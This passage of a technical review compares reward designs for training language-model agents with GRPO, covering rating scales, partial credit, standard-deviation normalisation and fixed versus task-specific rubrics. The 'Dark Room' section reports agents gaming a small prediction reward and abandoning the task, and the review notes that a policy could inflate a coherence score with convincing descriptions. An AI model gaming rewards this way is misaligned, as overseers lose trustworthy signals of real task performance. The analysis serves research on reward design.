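where v is 1 or 0 for a true/false verdict, or the rating as a share of 10. Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO in groups of eight, using a weaker judge (Qwen2.5-3B) and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-20B). A larger model then graded each trained policy on two tests. The table shows how many points out of 100 the policy gained from ratings instead of true/false verdicts. An asterisk marks gaps larger than the spread (standard deviation) between repeated training runs of either version.

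| Policy and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, weaker judge | −0.1 | −1.1 | +2.9 | +3.1* |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stronger judge | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +1.5* |
| Qwen3 1.7B, weaker judge | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1* |
| Qwen3 1.7B, stronger judge | +0.8* | +0.5 | +3.2* | −0.2 |

Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge. Only five gaps exceed the spread between runs, and four of those favour ratings. Ten wins out of 16 is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce at least that many 23% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests.

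### A difference in the prompts

The two versions may have differed in more than the scale. The true/false prompt asks the judge to explain first and then give its verdict. The rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, so the judge probably wrote the score first. The order made a difference in a separate experiment with true/false verdicts, where Zhang and colleagues found that policies did better in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict first, and worse in two.

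It is therefore fairer to compare the ratings with the verdict-first version of true/false. Both sets of results are published, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare them.

| Judge | Ratings against true/false, explanation first | Ratings against true/false, verdict first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | Won 3 of 8, average +0.4 points | Won 0 of 8, average −1.5 points |
| Stronger | Won 7 of 8, average +1.1 points | Won 7 of 8, average +1.1 points |

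With the weaker judge, ratings now do worse in all eight comparisons, and five of the gaps exceed the spread between runs. With the stronger judge, ratings still do better in seven of the eight, and four of the gaps exceed the spread. A finer scale seems to help only if the judge is good enough to use it. It is hard to say which row applies to Mobile-R1, because GPT-4o is far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter model, but scoring a whole phone run from its screenshots is also harder than checking one criterion in a written answer.

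Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, with the same model as its judge. Ratings did 0.4 to 2.4 points better on three of the four tests and 1.0 point worse on the other. These figures are less reliable because they come from each version's best checkpoint and have no measure of spread.

### Fewer ties, but not always better policies

Zhang and colleagues think ratings helped because they produced fewer ties. Their tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. Their uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward. In a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie (54%), but the group is not uniform and still produces an update. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven.

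However, uniform groups were already rare with true/false verdicts, at 3% to 8% of all groups, because several weighted criteria add up to many different totals. A single pass/fail verdict on a whole phone run would produce ties much more often, so the study may understate how much a finer scale can help there.

Another of the study's results also casts doubt on ties as the explanation. When the stronger judge gave true/false verdicts without explaining them, 39% of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's groups on medical questions were uniform, compared with 6% when it explained them first. Yet the policy trained on unexplained verdicts scored 26.2 and 32.3 on the two medical tests, compared with 26.1 and 32.1 for the one trained on explained verdicts. The tie figures cover only the first 80 steps of one training run, but if ties mattered much here, such a large increase in uniform groups should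 have noticeably lowered the scores.

### Repeatability and accuracy

The study's closest test of Mobile-R1's claim about variance had each judge assess the same answers five times. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, which seems to favour more levels. But the measure also favours them. It defines the agreement between two calls as

1 − |v_a − v_b|

so a 7 and an 8 agree by 90%, while a true and a false agree by 0%. A judge that chose 6, 7 or 8 at random on every call would average 91%. To match it, a true/false judge could depart from its usual verdict only about once in 20 calls.

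The measure also doesn't account for how much the answers differ, so a judge that chose at random between 7 and 8 for almost every answer would look very repeatable. Noise as a share of the differences between answers matters more for GRPO, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

Ratings raised the weaker judge's accuracy in three of four settings and lowered the stronger judge's in all four, measured against the verdicts of three larger models. Yet the stronger judge trained better policies with ratings. Accuracy isn't fully comparable between the two formats, because a rating gets partial credit for being close, but the results suggest that a designer can't choose a scale for training from accuracy alone.

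### When the policy gives the ratings

An experiment in *CoRPO* seems to contradict this result, because a four-level scale did better than a 0 to 10 scale. The policy, Qwen3-8B, read a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and rated both. Across 16 attempts at each problem, its average accuracy was 56% with four levels and 37% with the 0 to 10 scale. On a subject it hadn't trained on, the figures were 53% and 50%.

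But in this experiment the model being trained was the rater. A program set the reward by checking the two ratings against the known correct answer, so no outside judge was involved. The model learned to express its verdict more reliably on a short scale, but this doesn't show that an outside judge would score more consistently on one.

The longer scale hardly changed the policy's best performance. It solved 85% of problems at least once in 16 attempts with the 0 to 10 scale, and 83% with four levels. *CoRPO* suggests that small amounts of partial credit weakened the training signal on the longer scale. It doesn't explain how ratings from 0 to 10 were converted into rewards, so a difference in conversion could also be responsible.

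### Rewarding the best failure

The main argument in *CoRPO* is that graded rewards can lead GRPO to reinforce failed attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, pass/fail scores produce no update, but with graded scores GRPO reinforces the attempts that failed least badly. In *CoRPO*'s scheme, a wrong verdict earns −1, or −2 if the policy was confident. If seven of eight attempts get −1 and the other gets −2, the mean is −1.125, so the seven that got −1 have a positive advantage even though they were wrong. In one batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

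The same would happen with Mobile-R1's judge. If four runs all left the task unfinished and scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, their GRPO advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for the Taobao runs that scored 4, 3, 3 and 2. Training would therefore reinforce the best failed run as strongly as it reinforced the perfect Taobao run.

*CoRPO* replaces the group mean with a baseline that can't fall below a chosen threshold:

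baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

advantage = reward − baseline

With a threshold of 3, the four unfinished runs get −1, −2, −2 and −3, so training makes all of them less likely. When the group mean is above the threshold, the method works like GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. In *CoRPO*, the threshold applied to about 70% of attempts early in training and about 20% by the end.

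Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a failed attempt contains that is worth learning. In *CoRPO*'s task, a wrong verdict contains little. A phone agent that finds the right product but forgets to add it to the cart has done most of the task, and Mobile-R1's rubric gives partial credit so that training can use such runs. If a weak agent rarely succeeds, it would mostly learn what to avoid under a strict threshold. A lower threshold, such as 2, would be a compromise, but the scores don't show where to set it.

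The measured effects are small. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The threshold made policies slightly worse on the subject they trained on and slightly better on the other. *CoRPO* presents this as better generalisation. The tests contain only 196 coding problems and 157 mathematics problems, so a difference of 1.5 points is two or three problems.

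### Reward levels without a noisy judge

The number of levels can affect training by changing how noisy the judge's scores are and how much the policy can learn from them. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, tested only the second effect, because a program calculated their rewards exactly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to click the right place in a desktop screenshot. People had drawn a box around each target, and the reward depended on the distance between the click and the edge of the box.

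The chosen reward has six levels. A click near the centre of the box earns 1, one far outside it earns −1, and clicks in between earn −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.5. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks with this reward and three alternatives.

| Reward levels | MMBench-GUI | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 52.4% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 62.6% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
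| 6 | 81.0% | 63.1% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 80.6% | 61.5% | 52.3% | 64.8% |

The averages differ by at most 0.4 points, so there is no clear reason to prefer any of the settings. Feizi and colleagues had good reason to expect more levels to help, since about half of the model's errors were near misses, which a two-level reward can't distinguish from wild misses. But there was little room for improvement. After the 3-billion-parameter model had learned from examples, reinforcement learning added only about two points to its average. The benchmarks also count any click inside the box as correct, so they don't reward the extra precision that finer levels encourage.

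A continuous reward worked less well, and Feizi and colleagues say it gave a weak training signal. The reward's scale may be the reason. It was 1 minus the distance divided by the largest possible distance, so most near misses would have scored close to 1. The training algorithm, RLOO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so these small differences in reward stay small. GRPO does divide by it, which would have enlarged them.

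These results come from single clicks, where the model needs no partial credit for earlier steps. In a 14-step phone task, success is rarer and partial credit could matter more. Feizi and colleagues did not use rewards from judges because they considered them too unreliable.

### What to do with "partially satisfied"

Two systems that used judges made opposite decisions about partial credit. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the first, an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. Its judge originally marked each criterion as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). StepFun found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on the middle verdict. It therefore removed that verdict, so a partially satisfied desirable quality now earns nothing and a partially present fault counts as fully present.

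The threshold model predicts lower agreement on a middle level, since a middle level has a boundary on each side and the end levels have only one. But merging levels removes the noise at one boundary and increases it at the other. Suppose a judge rating a borderline case on a desirable quality gives each of two neighbouring verdicts half the time.

| The judge wavers between | Variance with three levels | Variance after merging |
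| --- | --- | --- |
| Not and partially satisfied | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Partially and fully satisfied | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Merging therefore reduces the variance only if judges are much less consistent at the lower boundary than at the upper one. StepFun reports that agreement was lower on the middle verdict, but does not say which boundary caused the disagreement. It also made the change to stop the agent from collecting partial credit for low-quality work.

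StepFun trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which also makes tied rewards less of a problem. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each report's actual reward with that prediction. Unlike in GRPO, reports with equal rewards can still produce an update if the prediction was wrong.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, kept partial credit when training a model to answer questions about images. A program checked the criteria that had a definite answer, and a judge scored the rest 0, 0.5 or 1. They made partial credit more consistent by training the judge on the median verdict of several stronger models, which raised its agreement with those medians from 77.0% to 93.1%. This suggests that a middle level needn't be noisy, although the test measured agreement with other models, not with people.

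Yu and colleagues also normalise each criterion within the group. Their reason is that some of the program's scores bunch together. When it compares text, for instance, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The system stretches the scores as follows:

new score = l + (u − l) · (s − min) / (max − min)

Here s is the original score, and min and max are the group's lowest and highest scores on that criterion. The lower limit l is 0 if min is below a threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit u is 1 if max is above the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91 become 1, 0.88, 0.75 and 0.5. These limits prevent a group of failures from being stretched to full credit.

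With that threshold, the stretching leaves the judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged in any group and affects only the program's finer scores. Unlike GDPO, it doesn't enlarge a judge's occasional errors, although GRPO's final division still can.

The system gives no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. It applies this rule to the stretched scores, so a text score of 0.97 that became 0.88 counts as partly met. An answer that is second best on two essential criteria in this way would therefore earn nothing, even if it was almost perfect on both.

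Training with the full system instead of a reward for the final answer alone raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three sets of training questions. Yu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the results for both methods. The full system combines the detailed criteria, the trained judge, the score stretching and the rule for essential criteria, so we can't tell from this comparison whether partial credit helped.

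### Training without the standard deviation

The argument for removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation was that dividing enlarges small, noisy differences in score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tests this with Llama-3.1-8B, trained to follow everyday instructions. A reward model, not a rubric judge, gave each answer a continuous score. Some versions of the training multiplied this score by a measure of how much the answer differed in wording or meaning from the others in its group. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's.

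| Reward | General instructions, with division | Without | Creative writing, with division | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons, by 3.5 to 7 points. The exception is well within the margin of error, which is about three to four points either way for creative writing. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so some of the differences could be chance, but their consistency makes this the best evidence that the division can be harmful.

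A continuous score is an extreme case because two equally good answers almost never tie, whereas a five-level judge would often give them the same score.

The division seems to matter less when a program calculates the reward exactly, as in the same paper's mathematics experiments. Feizi and colleagues also found little difference between RLOO and GRPO for clicking on screenshots, with averages of 65.7% and 65.3% respectively.

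### How a tiny reward took over training

An exact reward can still make the division harmful if it measures the wrong thing. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The extra reward for the step was

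λ · (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

where Φ_t is the prediction score at step t and λ is a small coefficient, usually 0.1. The sum over a whole run depends only on the first and last predictions, so it can't exceed 0.1. That is 1% of the reward for success.

Yet every run that kept this reward and GRPO's usual division collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task, so their predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about zero. The "dark room" in the title comes from an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

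The cause was the groups in which every run failed. Runs in such a group all have the same task reward, so most of the difference between them comes from the prediction reward. If other differences are negligible, λ cancels out of the advantages, just as the 4 does when a designer divides a judge's scores by 4. Choosing a smaller λ therefore doesn't help. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, Wang's agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%.

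The advantages in these runs reached 7 to 9 in size, which was possible because the software pooled the rewards of individual steps, up to 200 per group, instead of comparing only four totals. With the sample standard deviation, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. How an implementation groups its rewards can therefore matter more than the size of the coefficient.

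When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the prediction reward. Leaving out the groups where every run failed helped only partly.

Mobile-R1 also adds a small formatting reward to its main score. If the judge gives all four runs a 1, any difference in the formatting reward determines the whole update, whatever that reward's weight. More rating levels should make such ties rarer by separating failed runs by their progress. But finer scores don't fully prevent the problem, since Wang also saw the prediction reward do harm on WebShop, a simulated shop whose task score varies continuously from 0 to 1.

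The format reward is probably less dangerous than the prediction reward. Wang argues that a reward is more dangerous the longer it keeps varying within groups while dominating the update. In every collapse, the policy could also exploit the reward. The format reward stops varying once the policy has learned the format, and Mobile-R1's policy had largely learned it before the judge was introduced. A separate judge score for coherence would be riskier, because it would keep varying and a policy might raise it by describing its steps more convincingly.

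## Training experiments on fixed and task-specific dimensions

Mobile-R1 judges every phone task on the same two dimensions, and Gu and colleagues say this limits drift. Fixed dimensions keep scores comparable, so a rising average means the policy has improved by the same standard, and people have only one rubric to check. But a rubric broad enough for every task can miss what matters in a particular one. For example, "task completion" doesn't mention the time zone that a calendar task depends on. A policy can also learn to satisfy the fixed dimensions while still having faults that those dimensions don't cover.

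The debate combines two choices, whether the dimensions vary between tasks and whether they change during training. A task-specific rubric can still stay the same throughout training.

### AdaRubric: five dimensions for each kind of task

Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, prompts a language model to write a rubric from the task description. The rubric should have five dimensions that don't overlap, a weight for each, and an anchor for every level from 1 (broken) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (exemplary). For a task that chains several software services, the dimensions might include choosing the right service, passing correct parameters and recovering from errors. A program checks the rubric's format, and a template for the domain replaces any rubric that fails twice. AdaRubric then uses the same rubric for every run of that kind of task.

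The judge, GPT-4o, scores each step from 1 to 5 on each dimension. It also returns a confidence from 0 to 1, which here means how relevant the step is to the dimension. A typical web run has eight steps and takes 40 calls. The default formula for combining the steps is

dimension score = (s_1·c_1·w_1 + … + s_K·c_K·w_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where s is a step's score, c its confidence, and w a weight that rises until the last step counts 1.65 times as much as the first. The run's overall score is the weighted average of its dimension scores.

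As printed, this formula treats irrelevant steps as failures. Suppose only two of eight steps involve error recovery, and the agent handles both perfectly. With equal step weights and a confidence of 0 for the other six steps, the dimension score is 10/8, or 1.25, which is close to "broken". Another formula, in an appendix, divides by the total confidence and would return 5. Ding's proof that confidence weighting reduces noise applies only to the appendix version.

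Most of the training used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of runs, one preferred and one rejected. Before runs are paired, a filter removes those that score too low on any single dimension. A run with scores of 5, 5 and 1 can have a weighted average of 3.8, but the filter removes it because of the 1.

The table shows each judge's correlation with human ratings and its agreement with itself over three passes (Krippendorff's alpha), both on WebArena's simulated websites. The last three columns give the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy after training on each judge's pairs.

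| Judge | Correlation | Alpha | WebArena | ToolBench | AgentBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Eval (GPT-4o, fixed criteria) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 20.1% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Prometheus (13-billion-parameter judge) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 21.0% | 29.3% | 26.4% |
| One direct call, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| AdaRubric, weighted mean | 0.74 | 0.81 | 24.3% | 34.2% | 30.8% |
| AdaRubric with the dimension filter | 0.79 | 0.85 | 27.8% | 37.8% | 34.1% |

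AdaRubric also did better than Prometheus as a reward for PPO, with 30.2% success on WebArena against 23.6%. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with screenshots, its correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a direct call to a vision model.

### Whether the fixed baselines were fair

Ding concludes that the task-specific dimensions are the main cause of these gains, but the baselines in the table differ from AdaRubric in other ways. The direct judge makes one call with no rubric, while AdaRubric makes about 40 calls with anchors. Prometheus is a smaller model, and G-Eval's method was developed for judging written text.

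Fixed rubrics vary widely in how completely they cover agents' tasks. Five experts rated this coverage on a scale of 1 to 5. A generic rubric of helpfulness, safety and fluency scored 1.6, a hand-written template for the domain scored 3.7, and AdaRubric's rubrics scored 4.1. Mobile-R1's dimensions are fixed but written for agents, so they are closer to the template than to the generic rubric.

The extra calls alone could explain the better repeatability. If the direct judge's errors are independent, averaging two calls would raise its alpha from 0.69 to 0.82, and averaging three would raise it to 0.87, above AdaRubric's 0.85.

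The filter accounts for much of the rest. It keeps only 61.5% of the pairs. In a separate comparison of filters, AdaRubric with no filter had a correlation of 0.71 and trained a policy to 21.7% success on WebArena, 0.7 points above Prometheus. A designer could apply the same filter to any rubric with several dimensions, including a fixed one. Asking for one generated dimension instead of five lowered the correlation to 0.61, which is evidence for using several dimensions but not for varying them by task.

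Like simpler judges, AdaRubric sometimes gives too much credit for partial progress on tasks that can only succeed or fail. Ding examined 50 runs on which AdaRubric disagreed with people and found this error in 32% of them.

### DRACO: new criteria from new mistakes

AdaRubric writes its rubric before it sees any runs. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, instead had a judge write new criteria throughout training, based on the mistakes the policy was making at the time. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps that an agent operates by writing code. Each time a task comes up, the method works as follows:

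1. The policy makes six runs.
2. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the instruction, adds more after reading each run, and merges them into one list for the group.
3. GPT-5.4 marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable for every run, and cites the steps responsible.
4. A script drops the criteria that no run failed and calculates the reward as (passes − failures) / (passes + failures).

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, and DRACO then divides each run's advantage among its steps. When the advantage is positive, steps with a higher share of passes among their citations get more of it. For example, three steps with pass shares of 1, 0.5 and 0 get two thirds, one third and none of the advantage. When the advantage is negative, steps with more failures get more of it.

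Most criteria (84%) each applied to only one task. For example, one task was to follow the artists of all the indie songs in the user's playlists, and one of its criteria checked that the agent had used only the user's own playlists.

The comparison used a strong fixed rubric, which GPT-5.4 wrote after reading 720 runs by the untrained policy. Its 21 criteria apply to all tasks and include fetching complete data and stopping once the task is done. The table shows success rates on AppWorld's normal and harder tests and on a banking test not used in training.

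| Reward | Normal | Harder | Banking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Unit tests (program) | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed criteria, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New criteria | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| New criteria, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

Without step credit, replacing the fixed criteria with new ones changed results on the three tests by +1.0, −1.2 and +0.3 points, about as much as results varied between checkpoints. With step credit, the new criteria did better on all three tests, by 3.4, 2.1 and 1.7 points.

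Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the policy mastered the fixed list. Its pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 updates, and step credit can distinguish between steps only when a run has both passes and failures. Over all of training, step credit had no effect on 76% of runs with the fixed list and 48% of runs with new criteria.

The evidence for changing criteria is still limited. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so the 3.4-point difference could be partly due to chance. Their new criteria were also task-specific and updated during training, while the fixed ones were neither. Testing a list written once for each task would show which of the two matters.

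### Whether rewards from different stages are comparable

A changing rubric makes rewards from different stages of training hard to compare. Gandhi and colleagues matched 14 pairs of lists that GPT-5.4 had made for the same task at different updates, and only a little over half of the criteria corresponded. DRACO's runs passed 74% of their own criteria on average, compared with about 95% for the policies trained on the fixed list. But DRACO's runs passed 91% when the judge scored them on the fixed list, so their lower rewards came mostly from harder criteria rather than worse runs.

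GRPO can tolerate this because it compares runs only within a rollout group, and all runs in a group share one list of criteria. Dropping the criteria that every run passed doesn't affect the comparison either. If K criteria apply to all six runs and a run fails f of them, its reward is 1 − 2f/K. Dropping criteria that every run passed lowers K but leaves f unchanged. This stretches and shifts all six rewards in the same way, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect.

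The exception is a criterion that applies to some runs but not others. Suppose one run passes three of four criteria and gets a reward of 0.5. In another, the agent gives up early, so only two criteria apply. That run passes both and gets a reward of 1, even though the agent attempted less. This should be rare in DRACO, where only 1.9% of verdicts were "not applicable".

Other training methods compare rewards across tasks or over time. PPO trains a second network on earlier rewards to predict later ones, so its predictions go out of date when the criteria change. A fixed threshold like the one in *CoRPO* would become stricter as the criteria get harder. To monitor progress, a team can score the runs on a fixed list of criteria that isn't used in the reward, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

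Using the policy as its own judge adds another source of drift. Gandhi and colleagues sent GPT-5.4's scoring prompts to successive versions of the policy. Early in training, the policy passed 22% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and by the end it passed 35%. The criteria also changed, which may explain some of the increase. When the self-judge passed a criterion only if three calls agreed, the trained policy still reached 81.1% on the normal test, and the judging cost fell from $1,607 to $316.

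### ARCO: step scores that add up to the outcome

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, tie their changing criteria to a result that doesn't depend on the rubric. Their agents answer questions by searching a small set of passages. A rubric model writes three criteria for each step, scores the step on each from −1 to 1, and averages them. At the end, a program compares the agent's answer with the known one and sets the outcome R to 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the rubric model to reduce

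(s_1 + … + s_T − R)²

where s_t is the score of step t and T is the number of steps. A penalty keeps the wording of the criteria close to that of the starting model. The rubric model and the policy train on the same runs, so both change together.

The step scores should always add up to 0 or 1, so they keep roughly the same scale as the criteria change. A consistent scale matters more for ARCO than for GRPO, because ARCO compares each step with steps at the same position in runs of other questions. This scoring requires a final answer that someone can check, which phone tasks often lack.

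The sum also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 add up to 1, but so do −0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The scores for the final answer separated correct runs from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.87, where chance is 0.5. The AUC for search scores was only 0.58 to 0.65, although step scores would be most useful for searches.

To test whether changing the criteria from step to step helps, Tian and colleagues trained a version that used the same three criteria for every step in a dataset. On HotpotQA, the full system's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than this version's with a Qwen policy and 1.4 points higher with a Llama policy. The test set has only 500 questions, so 1.4 points is seven questions. The researchers also used those questions to choose each version's best checkpoint.

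Their baselines include three rubric methods that score whole runs with a fixed judge model, which provide a rough test of whether criteria should change over time. The table averages the published accuracy over three datasets and two policies.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Criteria written for each question, then fixed (RaR) | 37.6% |
| Criteria written for each run (CARMO) | 35.3% |
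| Criteria updated during training (RLER) | 35.2% |
| Program checks the final answer (Search-R1) | 39.9% |
| ARCO | 42.2% |

Fixed, question-specific criteria did better than updated criteria in all six settings, and better than criteria written for each run in five. When criteria are written for each run, two attempts at the same question may be judged by different standards. The three methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does count against the idea that a rubric must change with the policy to be useful.

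### RUBAS: fixed dimensions with programmed checks

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the dimensions fixed but varied the criteria under them from task to task. They trained agents to use software tools safely. The four dimensions were tool-use safety, argument safety (what the agent passes to a tool), response safety and helpfulness. For each of 2,353 training tasks, GPT-5.1 filled in templates such as "must call this tool" or "must not call that one".

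Programs check all of these criteria except one, which asks whether the agent refused the request. A small language model decides that, because keyword rules miss indirect refusals. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1 according to the weighted share of criteria met, and the rubric reward is

(w_1·r_1 + … + w_4·r_4) / (w_1 + … + w_4)

where r is a dimension's score and w its weight. The weights depend only on the type of task. For harmful requests, tool-use safety has a weight of 3 and helpfulness 0. For harmless ones, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and each safety dimension 0.5. Runs in the same rollout group share both the criteria and the weights.

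A programmed check gives the same result every time, so the scoring has no grader variance apart from refusals. The criteria can still be wrong or inconsistent. Loye and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write rubrics for 200 tasks five times, and the resulting scores differed from one another by 0.120 on average. They differed by 0.115 from the scores under a human-revised version, so having the model write a rubric again changed the scores about as much as having people correct it.

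Training Qwen3-8B cut its average rate of unsafe behaviour on four benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Training with a simpler rule-based reward cut the rate to 24.2%, and training with a safety model's single verdict cut it to 26.0%. Tool-calling accuracy was similar for all three. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the advantage over the rule-based reward was only 1.6 points.

The most relevant test compared the fixed weights with weights that a language model chose for each task. Across three policies, the fixed weights were 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety, and ranged from 1.0 point worse to 0.8 points better on tool use. Task-specific weights therefore brought no clear benefit, though the test may favour the fixed weights because Loye and colleagues had selected them through this kind of comparison. The researchers didn't test task-specific dimensions.

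Removing one dimension at a time showed that a fixed list can contain conflicting aims. Removing the response safety dimension lowered the safety score from 84.1% to 72.1%. Removing argument safety raised the score from 84.1% to 90.3% but lowered tool-calling accuracy by 3.8 points.

Phone runs would be harder to check this way. A tool call includes the tool's name and arguments, but a tap records only a position on the screen, so a program would also have to identify the button at that position.

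### Judging criteria together or separately

The designer of a rubric with several criteria must decide whether the judge should assess them in one call or in separate calls. Zhang and colleagues compared both approaches in their training experiments on medical and scientific answers, using true/false verdicts. Separate calls produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

| Judge | Separate calls did better | Average gain | Gaps larger than the spread between training runs |
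| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker (Qwen2.5-3B) | 5 of 8 | 1.2 points | 5, all favouring separate calls |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-20B) | 5 of 8 | 0.4 points | 2, both favouring separate calls |

Assessing all the criteria together made the weaker judge mark more of them as met at every position in the list, with the largest increase near the beginning and middle. The stronger judge's ratings changed much less.

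This leniency can give every answer in a rollout group the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from that group. When the weaker judge scored the Qwen3-1.7B policy's science answers, the share of such groups rose from 2.6% with separate calls to 33.8% with a single call, and the policy's scores on the two science tests fell by 1.1 and 2.2 points. With the stronger judge, the share rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%, and the scores hardly changed.

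The less reliable results for the 7-billion-parameter policy were evenly split, with each method ahead on two of the four tests.

Scoring each dimension in a separate call therefore seems worthwhile mainly for a weak judge. Separate calls may also reduce halo effects, as they did in the essay study, but on a phone task the judge has to process the screenshots again for every extra call. Splitting Mobile-R1's two dimensions into separate calls would roughly double the cost of judging, and might do little to improve a judge as capable as GPT-4o.
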